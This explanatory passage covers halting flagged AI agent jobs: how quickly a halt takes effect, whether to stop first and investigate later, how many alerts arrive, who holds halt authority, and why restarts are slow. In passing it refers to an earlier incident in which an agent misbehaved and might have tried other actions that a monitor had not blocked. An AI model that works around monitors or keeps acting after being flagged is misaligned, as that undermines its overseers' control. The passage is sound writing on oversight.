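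*Managing Frontier AI Risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 2.5 hours in the earlier incident are not directly comparable, because they include whatever investigation and discussion came before the run ended. If the reviewer had ordered such a halt on opening the alert, the agent would have stopped less than 19 minutes after the behaviour began. The system would have made little difference if the reviewer had still needed 2.5 hours to decide.

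A company can gain the most by stopping a job first and investigating afterwards, since a pause usually wastes only computing time. Halting the whole job also keeps the agent from trying other actions, which it could still do if a monitor blocked only one. But a company cannot halt a job at every alert. At 100,000 alerts a week, Anthropic would stop a job about every six seconds, and most of the alerts might be false alarms. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which alerts justify an immediate halt.

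Ghanem separates the authority to halt a system from the human roles of deciding what it should do and answering for its results. The person with that authority needs to act even if every automated check passes, because the checks may share the system's fault. That person can stop a job without fully understanding it, but someone has to understand it before letting it continue.

Restarting can take far longer than stopping. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI tightened its security after a halt and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. When the article was published, a significant number were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems.
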